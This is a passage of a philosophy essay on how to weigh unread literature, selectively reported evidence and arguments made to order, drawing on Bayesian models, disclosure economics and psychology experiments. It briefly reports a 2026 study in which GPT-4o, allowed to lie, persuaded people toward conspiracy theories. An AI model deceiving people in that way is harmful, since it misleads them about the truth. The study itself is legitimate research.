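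A small calculation shows where the argument goes wrong. Let q be the probability that the literature contains a defeater, and suppose that it would be in a single item. Someone who has read a random fraction f of the literature without meeting it should think that they have missed one with probability

q(1 − f) / (1 − qf)

Suppose that q is 60 per cent for compatibilism and 2 per cent for smoking, and that Sammy and Isa have each read 1 per cent of the relevant work. The probability that they have missed a defeater is then about 60 per cent for Sammy and 2 per cent for Isa. If each had read half, the probabilities would be about 43 and 1 per cent. Having read little leaves the probability close to q, so Sammy needs some other reason to think that q is high.

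Ballantyne's doubtful-fairness argument borrows an idea from statistics. A sample of evidence is fair if the process that selected it gave every possible sample of that size the same chance. According to the argument, you have an undermining defeater if you have reason to deny that your evidence is a fair sample, or even to suspend judgement about whether it is. Sammy's reading wasn't fair in this sense, because she was much more likely to come across some books than others.

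Pollsters want fair samples because such samples tend to have the same proportions as the population. But support for a conclusion is not proportional to the number of items of evidence on each side, since one good experiment can outweigh a hundred weak papers. The critic suggests that Sammy would learn more from a dozen classic articles and two classic books, recommended by specialists on opposing sides, than from the same number chosen at random. That seems right, but it doesn't justify a one-sided reading list. Sammy should worry about which way the selection leans if a compatibilist teacher chose everything she read, but not if she read a balanced list of classics.

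### The argument from respectable counter-evidence

The same critic agrees that Pat, Sammy and Holden have a problem, but puts it down to something more specific than the amount they have not read. Competent people have evidence that they lack and think that it counts against them. The critic calls someone a respectable inquirer on a question if they have a reasonable chance of interpreting their evidence correctly, and therefore a real chance of being right. Respectable inquirers need not be as well placed as you are. The argument has three premises:

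- If you know that respectable inquirers have evidence you lack, and that they take it to justify doubting or rejecting your belief, you have a defeater for believing it outright.
- On most controversial questions, you do know this.
- You usually have nothing that cancels the defeater.

It follows that most people are not justified in most of their outright beliefs about controversial questions.

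To believe something outright is to take it for granted in one's reasoning. If Pat could take behaviourism for granted, she could reason that whatever Chomsky wrote against it must be misleading and that she may ignore it. Harman, with thanks to Saul Kripke, discusses a paradox of this form. If I know something, I know that any evidence against it is misleading, and I should disregard misleading evidence, so I seem free to disregard any contrary evidence that turns up. Harman answers that once I acquire the new evidence, I may no longer know the thing, and then I am no longer free to disregard the evidence. Jeremy Fantl thinks that people can sometimes dismiss a relevant counterargument and still keep their knowledge, and that amateurs can do so more easily. Ballantyne (2024) questions this in *Let Me Think About It More*.

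It is reasonable to dismiss Rowbotham's flat-earth book unread, but dismissing Chomsky that way treats a competent scientist as a crank. The critic's explanation is that a person needs more evidence after learning of respectable opposition. For example, a juror who has heard only the eyewitnesses is not justified in believing that a man committed a double murder, though a newspaper reader may be justified in believing it on the same testimony.

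Anything that cancels the defeater must be independent of the original reasons for the belief, so Pat cannot answer Chomsky by citing Skinner. She could rely on a trustworthy reader of the review who says that it fails, or on evidence that Chomsky has often announced refutations that failed. Even if Holden has answered every objection he ever examined, he has examined very few compared with the thousands now in print, and he has no reason to think that the new ones resemble the old.

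The first premise of this argument is stronger than the probabilities alone justify, since it applies however good a person's own evidence is. Someone who starts out 99 per cent sure would still be 94 per cent sure after hearing of the specialist's objection to the bridge. A defender can reply that believing something outright takes more than thinking it highly probable. Harman notes that we do not believe of every ticket in a fair lottery that it will lose, though we may be over 99 per cent sure of each. On this reading, the argument requires only that Pat stop taking behaviourism for granted, which she can do while still thinking it more likely than not.

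Deciding which critics count as respectable is a harder problem. People dismiss Rowbotham partly because they are sure the earth is round, and a convinced behaviourist could dismiss Chomsky in the same way. The argument works only for people who can recognise competent critics without relying on the disputed belief, for example by the critics' training or by whether other specialists take them seriously.

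### Which way the missing evidence points

Evidence you haven't read can support a belief or count against it, so knowing that it exists should not always make you doubt. If it did, you would have to doubt almost everything you believe. Isa would have to doubt that smoking is bad for the lungs, and a lawyer who has read no scholarship on George Washington would have to doubt that Washington was the first president.

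Suppose Holden is 80 per cent confident in his view of government spending and thinks that reading all the new work would be equally likely to raise his confidence to 95 per cent or lower it to 65. These two outcomes average 80 per cent, so he has no reason to lower his confidence before reading. He still has a reason to read, because his opinion would probably change. If he learns that most of the new work rejects his view, he has a reason to lower his confidence, provided that such rejection is less likely if his view is true than if it is false.

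Ballantyne thinks it takes less to justify doubt. According to a review of his book in The Philosopher, he holds that people who can't name a specific bias in a literature they haven't read, such as tobacco-company funding for studies of nicotine, should become less confident in their controversial beliefs about the subject. This is sound advice when they have reason to think the literature leans against them, but an unbiased literature that is just as likely to support their belief is no reason to be less sure of it.

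The number of articles can matter indirectly, however. Holden's 80 per cent may have rested partly on the assumption that he had encountered all the serious objections. If so, the thousands of search results show that he had tested his view less well than he thought, and his confidence should fall. But if he drops to 75 per cent and then notices that the articles are still unread, he shouldn't lower it again, because that would count the same fact twice.

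In other cases, not having heard of an objection is reassuring. In a passage from his book, quoted on Audible's *Knowing Our Limits* page, Ballantyne describes the reply that if an unanswered objection existed, one would probably have heard of it by now. This should reassure Isa, because newspapers everywhere would report a serious challenge to the link between smoking and lung disease. It should give Sammy little reassurance, since even an excellent new argument about free will is unlikely to reach anyone outside philosophy.

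### Arguments that nobody has made

Sammy's books exist, whereas Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, asks whether merely possible disagreement should worry anyone. Kelly begins with a tyrant who has killed everyone who would have dissented from some view. The resulting agreement is no evidence that the view is true, so actual disagreement cannot always matter more than possible disagreement.

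Kelly then imagines a world in which everyone who has studied Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two, happens to favour one box. In our world, philosophers who know the same arguments are divided. Kelly thinks a student who has worked through all the arguments should reach the same conclusion in both worlds. Possible dissenters threaten that conclusion only if they would have good reasons, and then the threat comes from the reasons. This is persuasive for a student who can inspect the arguments, but Pat cannot inspect Chomsky's. Kelly accepts that when other people have evidence you lack, it makes sense to treat their beliefs as a sign of what that evidence shows. Imaginary critics cannot provide that sign, because nobody knows what they would have concluded.

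In *Counterfactual Philosophers* (2014), Ballantyne argues that reflecting on philosophers who could have been working today, but are not, can lead us to give up philosophical beliefs. Pigliucci describes an earlier talk on the argument in *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?* (2012). Some gifted people died young, and others chose different careers. Ballantyne thinks that if a group of them had used methods like ours to examine our best arguments for some position, they would very likely have given us defeaters for it.

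The obvious objection is that they might equally have found better arguments for the position, or answers to each other's objections. Ballantyne replies, according to *Knowing Our Limits*, a review of his 2019 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that merely possible answers do not cancel merely possible objections, because we would still be reasonably uncertain which were correct. But that uncertainty is a reason to lower our confidence only if we had not already allowed for it. Holden did not have to move from 80 per cent when the work he had not read might have pushed him either way, and work that nobody has written gives him even less evidence about which way to move.

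Pigliucci asked Ballantyne what follows from the argument in practice, since nobody can consult philosophers who do not exist. According to Pigliucci, Ballantyne wanted to argue for more humility without falling into outright scepticism. Pigliucci thought the worry had some force, and compared it with the possibility that physicists could have developed a successful theory without quarks. Anyone who denies that possibility is claiming that the data rule out every good alternative. The same claim about a philosophical position is harder to believe, because philosophers have much less data to narrow down the options. How seriously to take an argument that nobody has made therefore depends on how thoroughly capable people have already explored the alternatives.

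## Asking who looked for the argument, and how hard

As far as Pat knows, Chomsky attacked behaviourism because he thought it was wrong. Other critics settle on a conclusion first, perhaps because someone is paying them, and then look for arguments. If Pat learned that a writer had attacked Skinner because a publisher hired them to, she would want to know how hard it had been to find an argument.

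### The clever arguer

Yudkowsky's standard example is about two sealed boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. Various signs are evidence about which one it is. For instance, boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp. A clever arguer offers to work for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins the bidding. The arguer writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet, then fills the space above with signs that favour B and leaves out those that favour A. Unless owners tend to bid more when their box has the diamond, a listener can infer from the written conclusion who paid the arguer, but nothing about where the diamond is.

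In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) supposes that the arguer must tell the truth but can leave things out. If listeners simply added up the signs they heard, an arguer with enough signs to choose from could make them believe anything. Yudkowsky answers that the listener learns both that box B has a blue stamp and that the arguer chose to mention it.

*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* shows how much it can matter how a reporter chose what to report. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with equal prior probability. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the reporter would have described those three flips however they landed, each head doubles the odds, and the coin favours heads with probability 8/9 (89 per cent). If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other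 seven flips were tails, and that probability is 1/17 (6 per cent).

A listener who is wrong about how a reporter selects evidence can be badly misled even if every report is true. A coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time will still produce about a hundred tails in ten thousand flips, enough for someone to make it seem to favour tails by reporting only those. Open partisans do less harm because listeners can correct for a selection they know about.

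In the comments on his essay, Yudkowsky describes how belief should change while the arguer is still talking. Suppose the reporter announces the heads from ten flips one at a time, without saying which flips they were, and will stop when there are no more. The first head raises the probability that the coin favours heads from 50 per cent to just over 50, and the third raises it to 59. If the reporter then stops, the probability drops to 6 per cent. If the telephone line fails instead, it stays at 59, because there may have been more heads to come. Five heads in total would leave the probability at 50 per cent, and six or more would raise it.

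The Monty Hall problem illustrates the same point. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides $100,000. The host opens door 2, which is empty, and offers a switch to door 3. Suppose the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, choosing at random if there are two. The host was certain to open door 2 if the money is behind door 3, but had only a one in two chance of opening it if the money is behind door 1, so door 3 is twice as likely. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely. If the host offers a switch only to contestants who picked the right door, the contestant should stay.

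In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern examine when a listener can safely ignore how a speaker chose what to say. Roughly, the speaker must have been equally likely to make the statement in every situation consistent with it. They show that this condition does not often hold.

### What a made-to-order case is worth

A convincing case from a hired arguer is still at least weak evidence for its conclusion, because convincing cases are usually harder to make for falsehoods. Suppose a lawyer hired to show that a bridge is unsafe produces inspection reports of cracks in three of its four main cables. Few lawyers could do that for a sound bridge. If the lawyer instead talks mainly about the paint, the bridge is probably safer than one would have thought before the lawyer spoke.

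Yudkowsky also warns against using the idea of filtering to dismiss arguments one dislikes. People annoyed by an argument usually know the subject already, including the best arguments for their own side. They have no reason to suppose that the arguer is hiding favourable facts they haven't heard, so they should give the blue stamp its normal weight. The correction for filtering is for people who are new to a question and have heard only one side.

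A falsehood is harder to argue for when the arguer may use only accurate claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false. When the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was free to lie, arguing for the theories raised belief by 12 points on a 100-point scale and arguing against them lowered it by 13, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, the rise shrank to under 5 points, while the fall was still 11.

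In these experiments, arguments for true theories had a clear advantage over arguments for false ones only when the arguer had to tell the truth. Under that rule, the arguer's case for false theories still had some effect, but clever selection of facts may not be the only reason, since about 6 per cent of its checkable claims were still plainly false. The experiments also measured how much people changed their beliefs, not how good the arguments were.

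### A model of the search

An invented model shows how the value of an argument depends on the effort behind it. Someone wants to argue for a conclusion, such as "behaviourism is false", and makes n attempts to find a passable argument, meaning one that a competent reader could not dismiss at once. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 if the conclusion is true and 0.1 if it is false, independently of the others. The likelihood ratio for the news that at least one passable argument exists is

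(1 − 0.7^n) / (1 − 0.9^n)

and the ratio for the news that the search found none is 0.7^n / 0.9^n. The last column of the table gives the second ratio upside down, so that larger numbers count more heavily against the conclusion.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one argument if the conclusion is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio in favour if at least one exists | Ratio against if the search found none |
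|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 12 |
| 50 | almost 1 | 0.995 | 1.005 | about 290,000 |

Pat started out 80 per cent confident in behaviourism. If she hears that a critic found a passable argument at the first attempt, her confidence should fall to 57 per cent, just as it did when she heard about Chomsky. If ten attempts produced at least one such argument, it should fall only to 73 per cent, and if fifty did, it should hardly move. But if ten attempts produced none, it should rise to 98 per cent.

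When arguments are easy to produce, people can make many attempts, so a listener learns little from the existence of an argument and much more from a failure to find one. This matters more now that a language model can make fifty attempts in a few minutes.

Pat would learn more from the number of successes than from knowing only that there was at least one. Each success multiplies the odds of the conclusion by 3, and each failure multiplies them by 7/9. Exactly one success in ten attempts multiplies the odds by 3 × (7/9)^9, or about 0.31, which is evidence against the conclusion by about 3 to 1. Two successes multiply them by about 1.2, which is very slightly in favour. So a critic who made ten attempts and shows Pat their only passable argument has given her a reason to be more confident in behaviourism, provided she knows about the nine failures.

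### When the search was not real or the attempts were not independent

The last column of the table applies only if somebody looked for an argument. Pat learned very little from silence when she had asked nobody about Skinner's critics, and she also learns little from it if a critic may never have searched. Suppose she thinks the critic is equally likely to have made ten attempts or none. Hearing of no argument then counts against the conclusion by only 1.3 to 1, but hearing of one still counts in its favour by 1.5 to 1.

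Similar attempts to find an argument should count as fewer attempts than were made. If one person tries the same idea ten times in different words, that amounts to one attempt. Finding an argument then supports its conclusion by 3 to 1, and failing to find one counts against it by only 1.3 to 1. If the ten attempts amount to two independent ones, the ratios are 2.7 to 1 and 1.7 to 1. The same would apply to ten copies of a language model that tend to have the same ideas. Someone who treats the copies as independent will give too little weight to an argument the copies find and too much to their failure to find one.

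When a searcher's attempts share a blind spot, more failures can be weaker evidence against the conclusion. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the searcher cannot find this kind of argument, whether or not the conclusion is true. Ten failures then count against the conclusion by only about 2 to 1, and fifty by 1.02 to 1. A working searcher would almost certainly have found something in fifty attempts even if the conclusion were false, so fifty failures are mainly evidence that the searcher cannot find such arguments. A sensible check is to ask the same searcher for arguments on other questions where good ones are known to exist.

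### Cheap production in practice

Something like this has happened to job applications. A tailored cover letter used to be evidence of an able applicant, partly because it took effort to write. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a large online labour platform that gave some workers an AI cover-letter tool. Those workers' letters became better tailored to the jobs, but the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 per cent. Employers turned instead to work histories, which applicants cannot produce on demand.

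Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from Freelancer.com to simulate a market in which written applications give employers no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often than in the market before language models, and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. These results are about application letters, but they support the general point that when good texts become easy to make, people who could once rely on the existence of one need other evidence.

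Having more to choose from can also make a proposal less trustworthy to someone who cannot evaluate it. In an example from Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, a policy is worth x to the person who proposes it and 2 − x to the person who must approve it. The value of x varies at random with an average of 1, so an average policy is good for both. But the proposer sees several policies and puts forward the one with the highest x. With K policies to choose from, this is on average

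1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

With three policies the sum is 1.83, which leaves a small gain for the other side. With four it is 2.08, so someone who cannot judge the proposal does better to refuse.

Such suspicion can block good proposals as well as bad ones. Ali and colleagues also consider a case with eight policies, where the judge has a one in four chance of being able to tell whether the proposal is good for them. Because the judge might be informed, the proposer chooses a policy that benefits both sides about 84 per cent of the time. Yet an uninformed judge approves only about 17 per cent of proposals, because if they always approved, the proposer would choose selfishly too often for approval to be wise. Someone with a hundred arguments to pick from may have the same trouble being believed, even if they usually pick an honest one.

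### When silence is bad news

So far the listener has had to guess what the arguer left out, but two economists showed in 1981 that under certain conditions the arguer will reveal everything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that holds between zero and a hundred apples. The seller cannot lie but may be vague. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Vagueness gains the seller nothing, so the seller may as well give the number.

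If sellers of every quality kept quiet, buyers would pay an average price, and the seller with the best product could get more by proving its quality. Once that seller did so, the average quality of the silent sellers would fall, giving the next best seller a reason to speak, and so on until only the worst, with nothing to gain, stayed silent. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data who may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. In equilibrium the buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, and the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase.

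The results depend on several assumptions:

- The seller cannot lie, because the buyer can check what the seller says.
- Neither making a disclosure nor checking it costs anything.
- The buyer knows that the seller has the information, and can detect when the seller is holding some back.
- The buyer knows which facts would help the seller.

If these assumptions all held for the critic who made ten attempts, "I have at least one passable argument" would mean "I have exactly one". Pat should then treat the announcement as evidence for behaviourism by about 3 to 1, whereas without the assumptions it was evidence against it by 1.5 to 1.

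Arguments often violate the second assumption. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who would have to teach a patient four years' worth of medicine to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers. A critic who says "it would take too long to explain" may be bluffing or telling the truth. The listener may also be unable to take in the whole case. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only k pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Similarly, a reader who asks a hostile reviewer for their three best objections can assume that any others are no stronger than the weakest of the three.

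The third assumption fails whenever the listener doesn't know how much the speaker looked at. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, models a speaker who runs experiments in private and can prove each result, but cannot prove that there were no others. The listener therefore cannot tell whether the speaker has left out any results. If the speaker reports nothing, the listener cannot tell whether the experiments failed or none were run.

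*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) describes the best strategy for a speaker who has a lot of data and chooses what to disclose. Roughly, the speaker picks a claim, possibly an exaggerated one, and discloses enough data to match what one would expect if it were true. Extra data help the speaker do this even if they add nothing to what anyone knows, so people may collect too much when data are easy to collect. Listeners do better when the most telling kinds of data are hard to find if the claim is false, just as few lawyers could find cracked cables on a sound bridge.

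### Two arguers instead of one

Courts deal with filtered evidence by hearing both sides, hoping each will present what the other leaves out. AI debate relies on much the same idea. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when such competition brings out all the relevant information, assuming that the decision-maker can verify what each party says. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows what information exists and what each party wants may not need competition, since Grossman's reasoning can work with a single party. Competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed decision-maker. But it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. In other settings, the decision-maker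 needs both competition and scepticism.

Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes. Many real questions have more than two sides, and the right answer may be one neither party has an interest in defending.

The search model gives another reason not to infer much from the mere fact that each side has an argument. Suppose two equally able arguers take opposite sides and each makes ten attempts to find an argument. If both succeed, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, because one side's success cancels the other's. If only one succeeds, the ratio is about 18 to 1 in that side's favour. Only one side succeeds in about 36 per cent of cases with ten attempts each, but in only about half a per cent with fifty. When both sides can search that thoroughly, a judge will nearly always hear an argument from each and must decide on the content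 of the arguments.

### Can anyone fully model why a speaker spoke?

According to everything above, the listener should consider why the speaker said one thing and not another. Demski has argued that a Bayesian with limited computing power cannot always do this. Demski assumes that the listener's probabilities are computable, meaning that a program could calculate them, and that the listener is consistent enough never to give a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1. The listener must also believe that the speaker is honest, so that a claim is certain to be true given that the speaker makes it, and be open-minded enough to discover any simple rule the speaker may be following.

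Now suppose the speaker recites the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, in an order that a simple program generates. After hearing enough theorems, the listener becomes more than 50 per cent confident that the speaker is following the program. If so, the speaker will eventually state every theorem. Since the listener thinks the speaker is honest, they must then give every theorem, including those they have not heard yet, a probability above 50 per cent, and so must give its negation a probability below 50 per cent.

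But the listener's probabilities are computable, so a program could use them to separate all the statements that the axioms prove from all those they refute. Logicians have shown that no program can do this if the axioms are consistent, so no listener can meet all four assumptions.

One commenter asked why the listener could not believe in the rule and still be mistaken about which statements are theorems. Demski replied that standard Bayesian theory does not allow this. In that theory, a hypothesis immediately implies all its consequences, however long they would take to calculate. This is the requirement of logical omniscience again, applied to what other people will say.

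The same commenter also objected that the result has little to do with honesty or filtering. To the commenter, the problem seemed to come from requiring the listener to foresee everything the speaker will ever say, which nobody can do for a speaker more complicated than themselves. Demski answered that each assumption by itself is compatible with having a perfect model of the speaker among one's hypotheses, and that only the combination is impossible. But Demski conceded that, as a research result, it should be presented as a limit on how flexibly a certain kind of reasoner can learn.

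The objection seems right about ordinary cases. Pat can judge a hired critic using rough estimates of how many attempts the critic made and how often such attempts succeed when the conclusion is true and when it is false, without predicting the critic's every sentence. But Demski's result rules out a perfect general method for making the correction, so she will sometimes have to use a simplified model of the critic. If she is unsure which model is right, she can calculate the answer under each and average the results, weighting each model by how well it predicted what the critic said.

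## Errors people make with one-sided and easily recalled arguments

A listener who knows that someone has selected the evidence should allow for what is missing. Psychologists have found that people, on average, do this badly, even when they know they have heard only one side.

### Predicting a jury after hearing one side

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave 137 students six short cases adapted from real ones. In one, a union representative named Thornton went to a drugstore to talk to its employees on the shop floor, as he had done for three years. The manager told him to see them in a back room during their breaks, as the union contract allowed. When Thornton refused, the manager had him arrested for trespassing, and Thornton sued for false arrest.

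One group of students read the background and both sides' arguments, then voted on each case. The others read the background alone or with one side's arguments. Everyone predicted how many of 20 people who had read both sides would vote for the plaintiff, and gave a range they were 90 per cent sure contained the true number.

The experimenters made it easy to correct for the missing side. They told students repeatedly, in writing and aloud, that the jurors had read both sides, and explained that each student's reading had been assigned at random. The arguments added no facts to the background, and a reader could have guessed most of what the other side would say.

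| What the students read | Mean prediction of plaintiff votes, out of 20 | Mean width of the range | Mean error, in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Background and plaintiff's arguments | 12.3 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Background and defendant's arguments | 9.5 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Everything | 11.3 | 11.1 | 3.6 |

Students predicted almost three more votes for the plaintiff after reading the plaintiff's arguments than after reading the defendant's. Those who read only one side also gave slightly narrower ranges than those who read both, though they should have been less sure. Brenner and colleagues suggest that people are confident when their information is consistent, as one side's story usually is.

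One-sided reading didn't always make predictions less accurate. Students who had read only the defendant's arguments predicted as accurately as those who had read everything, but this may have been luck. Students who had read everything overestimated the plaintiff's votes by nearly two on average, so a bias towards the defendant happened to move predictions in the right direction.

The bias was larger when 203 other students watched actors play the lawyers in two of the cases, speaking for nearly four minutes a side. The mean predictions were 12.6 votes after the plaintiff's speech, 7.7 after the defendant's and 9.9 after both.

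In the last experiment, 149 students read one side of each of the same two cases. Before predicting the vote, half of them rated whether the other side's arguments were likely to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between predictions made from the plaintiff's side and from the defendant's side was 7.1 votes without this question and 2.7 with it. The question contained no information about the cases, so the students who were not asked it had failed to use something they already knew. This makes it hard to believe that it was reasonable for them to move towards whichever side they read because its arguments were better than the background had suggested.

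On average, the students who answered the question rated the missing side only slightly weaker, at 2.8 on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal. The bias therefore seems to come mainly from not thinking about the other side, and much less from thinking its case is weak.

The economist Benjamin Enke found a similar error with numbers in *What You See Is All There Is* (2020). Participants had to estimate an average, but tended to see only the figures that agreed with their first guess. Many averaged only the figures they saw. Further experiments suggested that many participants never thought of the missing figures, and that the error was more common when the correct calculation was more complex.

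### Judging arguments by how easily they come to mind

Someone who does think about the missing side may try to guess its arguments. When Pat hears that Skinner has a critic, she could spend a few minutes thinking of objections to behaviourism. If few came to mind, she might conclude that few exist. This is an example of the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples.

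Wänke, Bohner and Jurkowitsch (1997), in *There Are Many Reasons to Drive a BMW*, tested whether people even have to try. They showed 160 business students a series of advertisements for ten seconds each. One said that there were many reasons to choose a BMW over a Mercedes and asked the reader to name either one or ten. Other students saw a version about reasons not to choose a BMW. The students then rated both cars, and 97 of them said that they had not tried to think of any reasons. Those 97 gave the BMW these average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

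| The advertisement asked for | One reason | Ten reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to choose a BMW | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Reasons not to choose a BMW | 4.4 | 6.7 |

Students who saw a request for ten reasons against the BMW liked it more than those who saw a request for ten reasons in favour. The pattern was the same but weaker among the 63 students who did try to think of reasons. Wänke and colleagues conclude that imagining the task is hard has the same effect as finding it hard, although the students chose whether to try.

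If that is right, the students made a mistake. Ten reasons are hard to think of for almost any car, so the difficulty came more from the number requested than from the BMW. In an earlier experiment that Wänke and colleagues describe, people who had listed seven reasons for using public transport were less favourable to it than people who had listed three. But people who only read the lists found seven reasons more persuasive than three.

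### Do ease-of-recall effects replicate?

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1991) asked people for either a few or many examples of their own assertiveness, and reported that those who had to find many rated themselves as less assertive. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined 582 results from 263 of the studies that followed and found a medium-sized effect on average. They also found that studies showing the effect were more likely to be published, and estimated that correcting for this publication bias would shrink the effect by up to a third.

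Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a reanalysis on a blog about the reliability of psychology, argues that this correction was much too small. It mainly objects that seven data points, each based on fewer than ten people, had distorted the estimate. When larger studies counted for more, one standard correction put the effect at practically zero. A new analysis of published studies led to the same conclusion. There, 83 per cent of tests were statistically significant, but the distribution of results suggested that only about 8 per cent would have been if researchers had published every test they ran.

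Such corrections depend on assumptions about which studies go unpublished, so large new experiments are better evidence. Replication Index describes one from 2019, in which Yeager and colleagues repeated the assertiveness experiment with more than 1,300 people and found no significant effect. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, by Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer, tested whether ease of recall affects how confident witnesses are when they identify someone, and also repeated the 1991 experiment with 661 people. In three of its four studies, people rated the harder task as more difficult, as expected, but there was no evidence that this changed their ratings of confidence or assertiveness.

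The original finding about assertiveness therefore looks unreliable, though ease of recall may still affect other judgements. Replication Index itself lists a few better-supported results, for example about how expensive a shop seems, and suggests that people may rely more on ease when they have no settled opinion. Someone who has just heard of an unfamiliar dispute may be in that position. But the BMW experiment is a single study, and Kellogg Insight's *How Many Reasons Do You Need to Like BMWs?* describes later research in which friendlier wording seemed to make even ten reasons feel easy to find.

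### Listing reasons against your own answer

There is better evidence that people neglect reasons against an answer they have already chosen. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked volunteers general-knowledge questions with two answers to choose from, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. On the first ten questions, their average confidence was 72 per cent, but only 63 per cent of their answers were correct. On the next ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer. Average confidence fell to 70 per cent and accuracy rose to 67 per cent, which reduced their overconfidence from 9 percentage points to 3.

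A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which kind of reason mattered. After choosing an answer, each person wrote the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each.

| Reason written down | Overconfidence without writing reasons | Overconfidence with the reason |
|---|---|---|
| One for the chosen answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One against it | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
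| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

Only the people who wrote just a reason against their answer became significantly better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities came closer to how often they were right. Writing just a reason in favour made almost no difference, presumably because people were already thinking of one. The third group wrote both, but their reason against often just qualified the reason in favour, which may be why they gained so little.

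People also found it hard to argue against themselves. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people in the second group because those 11 had written mostly reasons supporting their answers, although the improvement was still significant with them included.

Writing down objections did not make people weigh them properly. In the first experiment, people rated the strength of each reason. Their confidence had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of their first reason for the chosen answer, but only −0.02 with the strength of their first reason against it. The exercise seems to have made people less confident in general, but not especially about the answers that faced stronger objections. Pat could likewise become suitably modest about all her opinions and still not notice which one had a serious critic.

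If the BMW result is genuine, this exercise could also backfire. Someone who tries to find ten objections to a belief and struggles after three may decide that the belief must be sound. Koriat and colleagues avoided this problem by asking volunteers for all the reasons they could find, without setting a number. The volunteers gave about three per question.

### Why a weak argument can lower belief

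People have mostly moved too far towards the arguments they heard, but in some experiments they moved away from them. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman called this the weak evidence effect, in which a weak argument for a claim makes people believe it less than if they had heard no argument.

In an example published by Brown University (2011), people estimated the chance that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Those who also read that the Senate had passed a $250 tax credit for buyers gave lower estimates. But a separate group that saw only the tax credit sentence rated it as evidence that more people would buy such cars.

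The effect also appeared when money was at stake. Before the 2010 elections, participants could take $10 for certain or receive $30 if the Republicans won the House of Representatives. The gamble is worth more on average to anyone who thinks the chance of a Republican win is above one in three. Some participants first read weak evidence for a Republican win. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2013), this evidence was that the Denver Post had endorsed a Republican in a close Colorado race. Participants who read such evidence were less likely to take the gamble.

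Fernbach and colleagues call this an error and attribute it to a narrow focus. People who read about a weak cause consider only whether that cause would be enough to produce the outcome, while people who aren't given a cause think of their own, which are probably better.

However, a listener might have a good reason to react this way. A weak argument, like faint praise, can suggest that the speaker has nothing better. Several readers made this point in an online discussion of the research, *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*. One added that such a small tax credit might show that Congress had only token interest in electric cars. Another replied that reacting this way would mislead people about a scientific study that happened to find weak evidence, since nobody had chosen that evidence to persuade them.

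According to their abstract, Fernbach and colleagues had ruled out this explanation in their second experiment. They also found the effect with everyday causes. For example, people became less willing to bet that milk would spoil after reading that the fridge had lost power for half an hour. This does not seem like the best argument of someone trying to persuade them. But inferences about the speaker may still play a part when there is an advocate.

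### The Stick Contest

*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) uses a game to test for such inferences. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, but the judge cannot. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks' average length is above 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below. Each contestant may show the judge one stick.

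Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. If the contestant picked it at random, it slightly favours "longer". If it is the longest of the five, every stick is 6 inches or less, and the average is almost certainly not above 5. The table gives the chance that the average is above 5, assuming that each stick is a whole number of inches and every length is equally likely. Before the judge sees any stick, that chance is 47 per cent.

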